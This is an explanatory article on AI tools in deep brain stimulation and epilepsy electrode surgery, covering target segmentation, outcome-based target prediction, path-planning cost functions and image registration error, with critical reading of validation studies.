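# AI guidance for surgery and electrode placement: clinical workflow, closed-loop safety and regulation

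## What AI guidance does during an operation

AI guidance for surgery is software that turns scans, video or recorded body signals into information about where an instrument is, where it should go or what it should do next. Most of it is machine learning, which means that developers train a program on examples. For instance, a program trained on scans on which experts have outlined a structure can then outline that structure on new scans. The output may be just a line on a screen, or it may move a camera or a robot arm, or change the settings of a device that stays in the body for years.

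In deep brain stimulation (DBS), implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a small structure deep in the brain. DBS is a good example to follow because AI can be used at nearly every step. Doctors use it mainly to treat Parkinson's disease, but also for some patients with essential tremor (shaking, mostly of the hands) or dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions that twist the body). The electrodes are a row of contacts near the tip of a thin implanted wire called a lead, which connects under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator below the collarbone.

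The target is the structure the surgeon aims for. A common target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a cluster of nerve cells a few millimetres across, with one on each side of the brain. Stimulating the STN can ease tremor, rigidity, difficulty starting movements and involuntary movements, according to *Artificial Intelligence for STN-DBS Surgical Planning in Parkinson’s Disease*, and patients can often take less medication afterwards.

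### Why a few millimetres matter

The STN is roughly egg-shaped, and *Anatomical targeting for electrode localization in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* gives its size as about 3 by 5 by 12 mm. Mavridis, Boviatsis and Anagnostopoulou (2013), in *Anatomy of the Human Subthalamic Nucleus*, measured it on MRI scans and in donated brains and found it about 8 mm long and 6 mm wide at one horizontal level. Part of the difference is probably because the nucleus lies at an angle, so a horizontal slice does not run along its axes. Duchin, Shamir and colleagues (2018), in *Patient-specific anatomical model for deep brain stimulation based on 7 Tesla MRI*, found that its size and position varied significantly across 72 patients.

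Most studies find that the best contacts for movement symptoms are in the upper outer region of the nucleus, as Koeglsperger, Palleis and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders*. Other regions of the nucleus belong to circuits for mood and thinking, and current that spreads into them can cause emotional and cognitive side effects.

Current can also spread to structures around the STN. The internal capsule, a thick bundle of fibres that carries movement commands down from the cortex, runs along the outer and front sides of the STN. Current that reaches it makes the facial muscles contract and can make speech sound strained. A tract that carries touch and joint sensation lies behind and below the STN, and stimulating it produces tingling on the opposite side of the body. Fibres of the nerve that moves the eye pass below the STN towards the midline.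 Stimulating them can turn one eye and cause double vision, though Koeglsperger and colleagues consider this extremely rare because the lead would have to be so far off target. The substantia nigra lies directly beneath the STN.

A 1999 case, which Schildkrout retells in *Depression With an Uncommon Cause*, shows how sharp these borders can be. Ten days after surgery, the team was testing the electrode contacts of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. Within five seconds of the team switching on the lowest contact on the left, she began to cry and said that she no longer wished to live. The depression lifted within 90 seconds after they switched it off. With her permission, they repeated the test twice and got the same result, while sham stimulation had no effect. The contact was in the substantia nigra. The next contact up, 2 mm away, became part of the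 combination that relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without psychiatric effects.

How much error a patient can tolerate is less settled. *Anatomical targeting for electrode localization* states that an error of only 2 mm can reduce the benefit and cause side effects. However, Ziechmann, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Repositioning of Deep Brain Stimulation Electrodes May Preserve Clinical Efficacy*, cite a meta-analysis of 1,391 patients in which errors up to 1.86 mm did not reduce the improvement in movement. Both can be true, because the meta-analysis result concerns movement, not mood or speech, and clinicians can often compensate for a slightly misplaced lead by using a different contact. Direction also matters, since an error of 1.5 mm towards the internal capsule is likely to do more harm than one of 1.5 mm along the length of the nucleus.

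Some misses are larger. *How accurately are subthalamic nucleus electrodes implanted* covers 226 electrodes that experienced clinicians placed. The median distance from the ideal spot was 1.62 mm, and 28 electrodes were more than 3 mm off.

### From the first scan to long-term stimulation

For a patient receiving a lead on each side, the order of events is much the same at every hospital, though the details differ.

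Before surgery the patient has an MRI scan. On ordinary hospital scanners the STN is hard to tell apart from the substantia nigra, so a person or a program has to decide which points of the image belong to each, a step called segmentation. Duchin and colleagues, who used an unusually strong scanner, marked the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) by hand and kept only those on which their experts agreed. The surgeon then picks a target point, either on the visible nucleus or from average coordinates relative to landmarks in the brain. The path to the target is a straight line from an entry point on the skull, chosen to avoid blood vessels.

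At this stage the plan exists only on images, and the team has to transfer it to the patient's head. They do this through registration, which finds the transformation that aligns one image with another, or an image with the patient. In the frame-based method, the surgeon fixes a rigid frame to the skull on the morning of surgery and takes a CT scan with the frame in view. Software then aligns the CT with the MRI and gives the target's position as coordinates that the surgeon can set on the frame. *Deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease* also describes a frameless method, in which the surgeon fixes seven small markers to the skull the day before surgery, takes a CT scan, and uses a probe in the operating room to match the markers on the head with those in the image.

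Once image and patient are aligned, the system can show a tracked instrument's position on the patient's own images, which is called navigation. The scan may be hours or days old, even though the display looks live, so it will not show any movement of the brain since imaging. This movement, called brain shift, can occur when fluid escapes through the opened skull, and can reach 2–4 mm according to Koeglsperger and colleagues.

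Many teams keep the patient awake for the next part. The surgeon advances a microelectrode, a very fine wire that picks up the firing of nearby nerve cells, through a small hole in the skull and looks for the pattern typical of the STN. According to Duchin and colleagues, the final track must show several millimetres of typical STN activity and lie far enough from the outer edge of the nucleus to keep current out of the internal capsule. After test stimulation, the surgeon puts in the lead. A CT scan in the following hours or days confirms its position and rules out bleeding. In *Utility of diffusion tensor imaging and generalized q-sampling imaging*, the team scanned after six hours and counted a lead as misplaced if it deviated by more than 2 mm. The pulse generator goes in on the same day or in a second operation.

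A clinician usually switches the stimulator on about a month after surgery. One reason to wait is that inserting a lead eases symptoms by itself, for up to two weeks and sometimes longer, which hides the current's effect. The clinician then tests the contacts one at a time, typically at 130 pulses a second, raising the current in small steps until symptoms ease and then until side effects appear. For daily use, the clinician chooses the contact that eases symptoms at the lowest current and has the widest gap between that current and the one that causes side effects.

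A session of this kind covers 20 to 30 settings and can take several hours. Newer leads have segmented contacts, which let the clinician steer current sideways. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible configurations at 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰, far more than anyone could try by hand.

AI can enter at each of these steps, and the last column shows who then has to do something about its output.

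| Step | What AI can supply | Who acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning | A sharper image, or an outline of the STN | The surgeon, who checks the outline and plans on it |
| Target choice | Proposed coordinates | The surgeon, who accepts, moves or rejects them |
| Path planning | Candidate paths, or a map of the risk of side effects | The surgeon |
| Alignment | A computed match between scans, or between scan and head | The team, which inspects the match before relying on it |
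| Implantation | An estimate, from the microelectrode signal, of whether the tip is in the STN | The surgeon, who advances, stops or changes track |
| Position check | The location of each contact on the new scan | The surgeon, who leaves the lead or moves it |
| Programming | A suggested contact and settings | The clinician, who tests and enters them |
| Long-term stimulation | An estimate of the patient's current state from brain signals | The clinician at the next visit, or the stimulator itself |

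Souei and colleagues reviewed 239 studies of AI in DBS for movement disorders. The largest group, 73 studies, dealt with stimulators that adjust themselves. Another 62 dealt with targeting, 36 with selecting patients and predicting their outcomes, and 27 with programming. Only about half of the studies (122) mentioned how a clinician would use the model. But the number of research papers is a poor guide to what hospitals already own. For example, the surgeons in *Utility of diffusion tensor imaging and generalized q-sampling imaging* planned their targets with automatic segmentation from a commercial package.

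### The guidance loop and the stimulation loop

AI guidance for surgery and electrode placement involves two loops. In the guidance loop, images or sensor readings change how a person or machine moves an instrument during surgery. In the stimulation loop, a recorded body signal changes the output of an implanted stimulator. Either loop can be open, meaning a person must act on the system's output, or closed, meaning the device acts on it by itself.

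Ziechmann and colleagues describe a guidance loop in which people run every step. Their patients are asleep, so the team does not test symptoms during surgery. The surgeon places the lead with the help of a robot, scans the head in the operating room and compares the lead's position with the plan. If the error exceeds 1.5 mm, or if the position makes side effects likely, the surgeon plans a new path and places the lead again. This happened in 38 of 172 patients with Parkinson's disease.

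A mistake in this loop can injure the patient within seconds, because each pass of a lead goes through brain tissue and a torn vessel bleeds immediately. *Symptomatic Treatment of Extrapyramidal Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders* puts the rate of bleeding inside the skull at about 1% for DBS. Most of these bleeds cause no symptoms, but some paralyse one side of the body, and withdrawing the lead does not undo the damage.

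The stimulation loop begins after surgery and may run for as long as the patient has the device. In the brain, the closed-loop version is adaptive DBS, which automatically adjusts its output in response to a recorded brain signal. Adaptive DBS does not have to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* distinguishes a stimulator that follows a fixed threshold from one whose model learns from data.

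Errors here are usually easier to reverse, as in the 1999 case, when the team switched off the woman's lowest contact. But she had an examiner beside her. At home, a bad rule can repeat for months before anyone connects it with what the patient feels (at 130 pulses a second, a stimulator delivers about 11 million pulses a day). Koeglsperger and colleagues, for example, list spread of current, disease progression, reduced medication and cognitive decline as reasons why walking can worsen after DBS. A patient who starts to freeze in doorways can't tell which of these is the cause, and the clinician may need several visits to find out.

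### Informing, directing and acting

These systems also differ in how directly their output affects the patient. Some show information and leave the decision open, some recommend a particular action that a person then carries out, and others carry out the action themselves.

Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compares a system that informs the surgeon with one that acts. Both recognise and track surgical instruments in the camera's view. Covidien's Instrument Exit Point marks on the screen where an instrument left the picture, while Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument in the centre. The recognition task is much the same, so the difference in risk comes mostly from what each system does with the output. When the output is wrong, Instrument Exit Point shows the surgeon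 a misleading mark, whereas Maestro has already moved the camera. Agler lists among the risks of autonomy that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it.

A deep brain stimulation (DBS) planning program that proposes target coordinates is a directing system. The surgeon has time to reject the coordinates, because they have no effect until someone sets the stereotactic frame. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, weakens this protection.

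Informing and directing are hard to separate in practice. An automatic outline of the STN nominally only informs the surgeon, but if the outline is 2 mm too far out, a surgeon who aims at a fixed point within it will also aim 2 mm too far out, much as if the software had proposed the target itself.

Official schemes classify software in similar ways. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* separates software whose information serves to inform clinical management, to drive it, or to treat or diagnose. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, divides the autonomous category into three levels. At the first, the software only makes a recommendation, which a doctor must accept or reject. At the second, it will go ahead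 unless a doctor stops it, but must first give the doctor a reasonable chance to do so. At the third, it starts treatment by itself and continues until a doctor intervenes. An adaptive stimulator in a patient's home is closest to the third level.

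## Choosing the target and planning the electrode's path

The target for a DBS lead is harder to choose than the entry point, because scans do not directly show where stimulation works best. Surgeons can estimate the location from the patient's anatomy or from the results of earlier operations, but these two methods do not always give the same location.

| Method | What it draws on | What the surgeon gets | What the surgeon can check |
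| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard coordinates | Average positions in other people's brains | Three distances from landmarks | Whether the point falls on the right structure, if the scan shows it |
| Direct reading of the MRI | The patient's own scan | A point on the visible nucleus | The same nucleus on a second type of scan |
| Segmentation network (SIS System) | Ordinary scans paired with scans from a much stronger scanner | A 3D outline of the nucleus | The outline against any borders that are visible |
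| Prediction from earlier patients (OptimMRI) | Anatomy and lead positions of patients who did well | A cross on the scan | The landmarks, and the cross against nearby anatomy |
| Individual brain map (Bullsai Identify) | The patient's own scans, including one that traces nerve fibres | A map of structures and fibre tracts | Whether the tracts run where anatomy says they should |
| Outcome map (Lead-DBS and related work) | Lead positions and results of many patients | A region that goes with good results | How well the template brain fits the patient's scan |

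### Standard coordinates and the patient's own MRI

The oldest method needs only two landmarks, the anterior and posterior commissures, which are small bundles of fibres that cross the midline of the brain. The surgeon draws a line between them and measures fixed distances from it. In *Prediction of Clinical Deep Brain Stimulation Target for Essential Tremor*, Engelhardt, Cuny and colleagues (2021) describe how surgeons at their hospital in Bordeaux targeted the ventral intermediate nucleus (Vim), the part of the thalamus usually stimulated for essential tremor. They started 13 mm to the side of the line's midpoint and 4 mm behind it. Other published methods for tremor use sideways distances from 11.2 to 15.36 mm.

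Fixed distances don't account for differences between brains. In the 144 nuclei that Duchin and colleagues measured, the centre of the STN lay between 8 and 13 mm from the midline, and it tended to lie further out in older patients. Since the nucleus is only about 4 mm wide, a surgeon who aims at the average will land on or beyond its edge in patients at either extreme. Surgeons still use the method because the coordinates are only a first guess, which they then correct with microelectrode recordings. The method may even work well without the recordings. Engelhardt and colleagues cite two non-randomised studies in which tremor patients who had surgery asleep, guided by coordinates alone, improved about as much as patients who had the standard awake operation.

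If the nucleus is visible, the surgeon can aim at it directly. *Comparison of Direct and Indirect Targeting Methods* (Tonge, 2016) found that direct targeting of the subthalamic nucleus (STN) used about one fewer microelectrode track than indirect targeting, and that the central track became the final one in more patients.

But the nucleus may not lie exactly where it appears on a scan. In a *comparative study of microelectrode recording based STN location* (2016), the STN reached higher on MRI than in the recordings, even with a stronger scanner. Duchin and colleagues found no such bias in 21 cases. However, they compared the length of the track inside the nucleus, and the lengths from MRI and recordings can match even if one segment sits a millimetre higher.

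The Vim is harder to locate, because ordinary MRI barely separates the nuclei of the thalamus. Surgeons can overlay an atlas, but atlases differ. Zilberman, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of thalamic atlases and segmentation techniques*, compared six and found that the borders between motor and sensory nuclei varied significantly.

### Segmentation with the help of stronger scanners

Most hospitals have MRI scanners with a magnet strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). Scanners at 7T show the STN much more clearly but are rare. The SIS System, from the US company Surgical Information Sciences, uses a neural network to predict the outline of each nucleus from an ordinary scan. To train it, the developers collected both kinds of scan from the same people and used the outlines from the 7T images as the correct answers. FDA (2024) describes the output as a 3D model of the patient's own nuclei,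 for use alongside other clinical methods.

The first validation study, from 2017, appears in Innolitics' *SIS Software*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA summary. It covered 68 STNs in 34 people whose scans were not used in development. Experts outlined each nucleus by hand, with the help of the 7T image, to provide the reference. The centre of the predicted nucleus lay within 2 mm of the reference centre in 95% of cases, so about three of the 68 had a larger error. Surface distances were smaller, with 90% below 0.8 mm. Results were similar when the company added the Vim in 2024, with 90% of centre distances below 1.83 mm and 90% of surface distances below 0.86 mm.

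Surface distances make the system look more accurate than centre distances do, and they seem to be the figures that other sources repeat. For example, *Lead location as a determinant of motor benefit* describes the system as accurate to less than a millimetre, which does not match the centre distances. The company claims about 70% better accuracy than atlas-based systems, according to Applied Radiology's *Updated Algorithm Provides New Visualization Capabilities for Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery*. The 2017 summary compares the 95% success rate with 20% for standard care, but the company estimated the 20% from the literature rather than measuring it in the same patients.

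The reference also has limits. Duchin and colleagues used voxels 0.4 mm across and 0.8 or 1 mm thick. About a quarter of the voxels in an STN lie on its surface, where it is hardest to tell what belongs to the nucleus. Their paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. Neither validation study followed patients to see whether they did better.

### What an overlap score can hide

Validation studies of segmentation often report a Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The SIS System scored 0.64 for the STN and 0.7 for the Vim. *Precise Electrode Co‐Alignment in Deep Brain Stimulation Fusing Neuroimaging and Electrophysiology* reports a score of 0.62 for the STN from another network, whose developers treat its outline as a starting point for manual correction.

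Quite different errors can produce the same Dice coefficient. For example, an idealised STN can be represented as an ellipsoid 12.3 mm long, 8.5 mm deep and 4.2 mm wide, the average right-side dimensions in Duchin and colleagues' patients. Moving a perfect copy of this ellipsoid 1 mm along its narrowest axis lowers the Dice coefficient to about 0.64, as does moving it 3 mm along its longest axis.

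High scores can also mislead. If the copy stays in place but is cut 2 mm short at one end, the Dice coefficient is still 0.96, because the tip of an ellipsoid contains very little volume. But a surgeon who measures the target from that end will aim 2 mm away from the intended point. A high mean Dice coefficient is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for a target near the edge of the nucleus, such as the upper outer part of the STN.

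### Predicting the target from patients who did well

Even with a perfect outline of the nucleus, surgeons still have to choose where in it to aim. Engelhardt and colleagues tried to predict the position of the working contact without outlining the nucleus first. Their method became the basis of OptimMRI, a product of the French company RebrAIn.

They began with 15 tremor patients (29 leads) who had done well, with a median tremor improvement of 72%. On each side of each brain, neurosurgeons marked 18 landmarks that are easy to find on a 1.5T scan, such as the edges of the thalamus. A program then learned to predict the position of the active contact from the positions of the landmarks. Two of the three methods that the team tried rest on similarity to earlier patients:

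F(x) = α₁K(x, X₁) + α₂K(x, X₂) + … + αₙK(x, Xₙ)

Here x is the list of the new patient's landmark positions, and X₁ to Xₙ are the corresponding lists for the training cases. K is 1 for two identical brains and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The program learns the weights α during training and computes the sum separately for each of the three coordinates. Support vector regression uses only some of the training cases and adds a constant, while kernel ridge regression uses all of them. The third method was a neural network.

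To test each method, the team left out one patient at a time, trained on the other 14 and measured the distance between the predicted point and the active contact. The mean error was 1.33 mm for support vector regression, 2.51 mm for the neural network and 4.43 mm for kernel ridge regression. Always guessing the average contact position would give an error of perhaps 2 to 3 mm, judging by how widely the contacts were spread. On that rough estimate, only support vector regression is clearly more accurate than that guess. Its 1.33 mm error is probably somewhat optimistic, since the team seems to have tuned the method on the same 15 patients.

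The team then operated on nine patients using the predicted targets, under general anaesthesia and without microelectrode recordings. They used kernel ridge regression, the weakest of the three models, because a clinical trial already under way had fixed the choice. The median improvement was 64%, close to the 66–78% that Engelhardt and colleagues quote for awake surgery. Four of the nine patients improved by more than 66%, and two operations failed. In one failure, the leads passed 3.8 and 8.5 mm from the planned target, so the result is weak evidence about the prediction. In the other, they passed about 2 and 0.9 mm from the target, and the tremor returned after three months.

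RebrAIn's product has changed since then. According to FDA (2024), the developers trained OptimMRI on a proprietary clinical database, and a user takes part in the segmentation. The output is the patient's MRI with a 3D cross at each calculated position. Lobo reports in *Rebrain’s AI software to optimize brain targeting approved by FDA* that trained neurosurgeons verify the prediction before the hospital gets the marked scan back. In *French Company Pioneers Artificial Intelligence for Brain Targeting*, the company's chief executive told the Focused Ultrasound Foundation that doctors had used the software in nearly 500 treatments and that it reproduces "what the best physicians do manually".

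### Why agreement with experts is not enough

According to Innolitics, the accuracy test behind OptimMRI's first US clearance had medical professionals mark the STN on 44 MRIs and the Vim on 31. OptimMRI's maker compared the results with those of two planning programs already on the market, Brainlab's Guide XT and Medtronic's SureTune4. At least 90% of the surface distances were 2 mm or less. This shows that OptimMRI puts the structures roughly where other software does, but the test did not involve patient outcomes.

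Engelhardt and colleagues' data give a reason to doubt that the centre of the Vim is the right place for an electrode. In patients with excellent results, the active contact was on average 2.45 mm from the Vim on the atlas, although another contact on the same lead was only 0.83 mm away. Nearly half of the active contacts were in an area beneath the thalamus. Software that hit the centre of the Vim every time would have scored well against the atlas but missed the spot that worked in many of these patients. Part of the gap may come from errors in fitting the atlas, but Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that only results in patients, not a check against anatomy, can validate a target.

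Experts can also share a bias. Isaacs, Heijmans and colleagues (2021) found that neurosurgeons placed the subthalamic nucleus target lower on 3T scans than on 7T scans (*Variability in subthalamic nucleus targeting for deep brain stimulation*). A program trained on plans from 3T scans would learn the lower target, and surgeons who also use 3T scans would agree with it.

PARKEO 2 is a randomised trial of the 18-landmark approach in Parkinson's disease, with motor improvement after one year as its main outcome. According to Veeva's *Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, one group has surgery asleep on the predicted target without microelectrode recordings, and the other has each hospital's usual targeting with recordings. The hypothesis is that the first group will do no worse. Because the trial changes the target, the anaesthesia and the recordings together, a good result would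 support the combination but would not show that the predicted target is better than a standard coordinate.

### Maps of connections and maps of outcomes

Some teams look for the target by mapping connections in the patient's brain. Diffusion MRI measures how water moves in tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace the main tracts. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen. In a resting-state scan, the patient lies still, and regions whose signals rise and fall together probably belong to the same network.

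Turing Medical's Bullsai Identify shows why it is worth checking which of these a product uses. Shapiro's *FDA clears brain mapping tool for neuromodulation therapies* describes AI that combines anatomy and connectivity into a map of one person's brain, which doctors can use to find the best target. In the article, an adviser to the company says this can lead to fewer side effects and better outcomes. The version that FDA cleared in 2024 is narrower and does not process resting-state scans. It segments structures and traces fibre tracts from diffusion MRI, using an algorithm that imitates how anatomists pick out tracts by hand. Clinical experts judged the accuracy of the maps, and the clearance summary gives no error in millimetres. The surgeon views the results in other planning software.

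Cirrus, from Sora Neuroscience, uses resting-state scans to map motor, language and vision networks. Its developers at WashU Medicine intend it for tumour and epilepsy surgery rather than DBS. According to the indications reproduced by Innolitics, healthy people's maps varied between repeat scans when nothing should have changed, and the maps do not replace direct testing of brain function.

The last approach pools results from many patients, and a common tool for it is Lead-DBS, a free research program. The software finds the lead on the scan after surgery and warps the image of the patient's brain to fit a template, so that leads from different patients share one coordinate system. Researchers can then estimate how far the current spread in each patient and look for places where stimulation was associated with good results, often called sweet spots. These can differ by symptom. Boutet,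 Germann and colleagues (2021), in *Sign-specific stimulation ‘hot’ and ‘cold’ spots in Parkinson’s disease*, mapped them separately for individual signs of the disease.

The electrode's location within the subthalamic nucleus (STN) seems to matter a lot. *Dorsal subthalamic nucleus targeting in deep brain stimulation* used 7T scans to find the part of the STN that connects to motor areas. Electrodes in that part improved movement on the treated side of the body by 80%, against 52% for electrodes elsewhere in the nucleus. Microelectrode recordings did not reliably tell the two parts apart, which is a problem for studies that use recordings as the reference. The study did not assign patients to one position or the other, so some of the difference in improvement may come from the patients or from how their surgery went.

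The evidence for tremor is less clear. In *Active contact proximity to the cerebellothalamic tract predicts initial therapeutic current requirement*, patients whose active contact was near a tract from the cerebellum to the thalamus needed less current at first, but the distance did not predict how well they did in the long term. *Patient‐Reported Feedback Suggests an Alternative Sweet Spot for Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* proposes a different location. An outcome map also covers only places where surgeons have already put leads, so it gives no information about spots that nobody has stimulated.

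A trial can compare targets directly when one lead reaches both. *Deep brain stimulation for arm tremor* reports an Oslo team's trial in 45 patients, whose leads passed through the Vim and the area just beneath it. Each patient received three months of stimulation at each target, in random order, and neither the patient nor the examiner knew which target was active. Each patient therefore serves as their own comparison, and the surgery is the same for both targets.

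### How software chooses a path

After choosing a target, the surgeon plans a path to it. The entry angle affects the benefit as well as the risk. In one of Duchin and colleagues' patients, the lead crossed only 3 mm of the STN, and their model suggested that a different angle would have kept more of the lead inside the STN and so given more usable contacts.

Planning software is most useful when there are many electrodes. In stereoelectroencephalography (SEEG), surgeons implant several thin recording electrodes to find out where a patient's seizures start. The greatest danger is a torn blood vessel, and bleeding causes significant harm in 2–3% of cases, according to *Computer-assisted stereoelectroencephalography planning*. *Previous, current, and future stereotactic EEG techniques for localising epileptic foci* lists what surgeons want from each path:

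- it enters at the crown of a fold of the brain, as close to perpendicular to the skull as possible
- it stays far from vessels and from the other electrodes
- it passes through as much grey matter as possible, where the seizure signals are
- it is short, because a long electrode can bend away from its course

EpiNav, a program from University College London and King's College London, weighs most of these automatically. *Refining Planning for Stereoelectroencephalography* describes the preparation, in which the software aligns all the scans with one reference MRI and divides the brain into regions. To find the blood vessels, a filter picks out tube-like shapes in an angiogram, a set of X-ray images that the team takes after injecting dye into the arteries. A person sets the brightness threshold above which these shapes count as vessels. The clinical team decides which regions the electrodes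 should sample.

A typical planner first draws straight lines from many possible entry points to the target. It then discards every line that breaks a hard constraint, such as a minimum distance from a vessel, whatever the line's other merits. It scores the remaining lines with a cost function, which is a weighted sum of penalties, and chooses the line with the lowest total. Because the penalties are added together, a good angle can make up for a vessel that is rather close.

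In this example with invented numbers, the hard limits require a path to be at least 3 mm from the nearest vessel, at most 30° from perpendicular and at most 100 mm long. The vessel penalty falls from 1 at 3 mm to 0 at 8 mm, and the angle and length penalties rise from 0 to 1 at their limits.

| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to nearest vessel | 4 mm (penalty 0.8) | 7 mm (penalty 0.2) |
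| Angle from perpendicular | 6° (penalty 0.2) | 24° (penalty 0.8) |
| Length | 60 mm (penalty 0.6) | 70 mm (penalty 0.7) |
| Total with equal weights | **1.6** | 1.7 |
| Total with double weight on vessels | 2.4 | **1.9** |

With equal weights, the program recommends path A. Doubling the weight on vessels changes the recommendation to path B, as does any weight above about 1.17. Both paths satisfy the hard limits, and nothing about the patient has changed. The recommendation depends on how much the person who set the weights worried about bleeding compared with a drill slipping on slanted bone. A surgeon needs to see several candidate paths with each measurement listed separately, because a single total hides this trade-off.

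With many electrodes, the best individual paths may collide. If each of ten electrodes had 20 acceptable paths, there would be about ten trillion combinations, too many to compare by hand. A surgeon can still inspect, path by path, the combination the program proposes.

Some programs also learn from a hospital's earlier implantations, so that their suggestions more closely resemble its surgeons' choices. *Computer-assisted stereoelectroencephalography planning* reports that this improves planning. It probably also makes surgeons more willing to accept the plans, but it carries over local habits, good or bad. In DBS, *Machine learning-based optimization of dual subthalamic nucleus and substantia nigra targeting* (Leavitt, Negahbani and Gharabaghi, 2026) applies machine learning to a plan that has to serve two targets.

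The evidence for automated path planning is good on speed and calculated safety. *Automation Advances in Stereoelectroencephalography Planning* reports that the programs take a fraction of the time of manual planning and improve the safety measurements. It also reports that outside experts, without knowing who had made each plan, rated the automated plans as highly as those of human experts. But the programs optimise those same safety measurements, so the improvement is to be expected. A lower rate of bleeding would be better evidence, but it is hard to demonstrate, because a trial would need roughly 1,800 patients in each group to show that software halves a 2.5% rate of serious bleeding.

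The randomised trial in *Comparison of robotic and manual implantation of intracerebral electrodes* used EpiNav but does not fill the gap. The team planned every patient's electrodes with the program before randomisation, so the two groups differed only in how the surgeon put the electrodes in.

### Unusual brains, different scanners and missed vessels

A prediction model is least reliable for patients who differ from the ones it was trained on. In the similarity formula above, every K falls towards zero when a new brain resembles none of the training cases, so the prediction approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the patient. For kernel ridge regression as Engelhardt and colleagues write it, that constant is the origin of the coordinate system. Unless the developers added a check, the surgeon would still get a definite point, with no warning that the training data contained no similar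 cases.

This is a practical concern because the patients who most need an easier operation are often unusual. The nine patients in Bordeaux had surgery asleep because age, brain shrinkage or their own refusal ruled out awake surgery. Their median age was 71, compared with 64 in the training group.

Scanners cause a similar problem. Engelhardt and colleagues' training scans came from one hospital's 1.5T protocol, and a different machine or setting can change the contrast at the borders that a person or program relies on. Patients with tremor also move during the scan, which blurs small structures. Duchin and colleagues dealt with this by using a second type of scan that is less sensitive to motion, but automated software can do the same only if the hospital took both scans.

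Warping to a template can fail outright. When Engelhardt and colleagues used Lead-DBS to transfer their 29 active contacts to a standard brain, three landed in implausible places, one in the brainstem and two in the white matter above the target region. The team could not correct the errors, so they excluded those contacts. Errors that large are easy to spot, but a 2 mm error would put the contact in a plausible neighbouring structure, and nobody would have a reason to exclude it.

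The most dangerous error in path planning is a vessel missing from the model. In the EpiNav study, the team injected dye into the carotid artery on the side of the implantation and into one vertebral artery, depending on the plan and the patient's anatomy. A vessel that neither artery fills would not appear, and a threshold set too high would remove thin vessels that do appear. The cost function increases the danger because it favours regions that look empty. In the invented example, path B scored best because its nearest known vessel was 7 mm away, and its score would have been the same if the angiogram had missed a vessel 1 mm from the path.

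## Aligning the plan with the patient and estimating the error

Transferring the planned path from the scan to the patient's head takes several steps, and each of them adds some error.

### Matching scans and heads

Most registration in brain surgery is rigid, meaning the software shifts and rotates one image to fit another without bending or stretching it. It has to find only six numbers, three for the shift and three for the rotation. MRI and CT are hard to align because the same tissue looks different on each (bone is bright on CT and dark on most MRI scans). Many programs therefore use mutual information, a score that is high when the brightness at a point in one image predicts the brightness at the same point in the other well. The program tries small shifts and rotations until the score stops improving. If it starts too far from the correct alignment, it can stop at a wrong one.

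The scan then has to be aligned with the patient's head. In frame-based surgery, the surgeon attaches a cage of rods to the frame for the CT scan. The rods appear as dots on each slice, and the software uses them to calculate where every point of the scan lies relative to the frame.

Without a frame, the surgeon can touch points on the head with a tracked pointer, and the software fits them to the same points on the scan. According to *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, the ears, eyes and nose are poor choices because they are hard to touch precisely and are not widely spread over the head. Markers glued to the scalp can go anywhere, but they require an extra scan and must stay in place until surgery. Markers screwed into the skull do not slide with the skin. Surface matching needs no markers. The surgeon traces the forehead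 and face, and the software fits the traced points to the skin on the scan. Much of the forehead is smooth, so the points can shift slightly along it without fitting much worse.

With a CT scanner in the operating room, the team can scan the head while a tracked reference is attached to it. The navigation system can then calculate where the new scan lies in the room, and software aligns the older scans with the new one. An MRI scanner in the operating room can also show the brain tissue itself, but few hospitals have one.

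*Deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* compares three of these methods in 18 patients. In the horizontal plane, the leads were on average 1.82 mm from the target with a frame, 1.71 mm with bone markers and 1.91 mm with CT in the operating room. The differences were not statistically significant, but groups of five to seven patients are too small to show that the methods are equally accurate. Two of the seven bone-marker patients have identical errors on both sides, to a hundredth of a millimetre, which looks like a copying mistake.

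### Learned registration and synthetic CT

Deformable registration gives each point of the image its own displacement, so it can follow tissue that has changed shape, which a rigid match cannot do. Conventional programs search for these displacements separately for each patient, while a learned program predicts them after training on many examples. *From Pre- to Intra-operative MRI* (2026), for example, describes a network that predicts how the brain deforms during temporal lobe surgery for epilepsy.

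The hardest tests come from tumour surgery, where surgeons use ultrasound to see how the brain has moved. Cepeda, Esteban-Sinovas and colleagues (2026), in *What neurosurgeons need to see*, trained a network to turn ultrasound into an MRI-like image and used a second network to align the patient's earlier MRI with it. In 14 patients, with 215 pairs of landmarks that two experts had placed, the mean error fell from 6.27 mm to 5.86 mm. A conventional program alone reached 5.85 mm, so the learned steps added no accuracy. They did supply an image of the cavity left by the tumour, which cannot be made by warping a preoperative scan.

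The computed deformation was smooth and did not fold tissue over itself in any patient. Checking for folding is a common test of whether a deformation is physically possible, but an alignment can pass it and still be almost 6 mm off. Some of the measured error comes from the landmarks, since experts who mark such points on ultrasound typically differ by about 1.9 mm. Other teams have had similar difficulty. *The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge* (2025) provided 99 training cases for the 2025 round of a public competition on the same task. According to Cepeda and colleagues, the best entry in that round reduced the error only from 4.81 to 4.42 mm.

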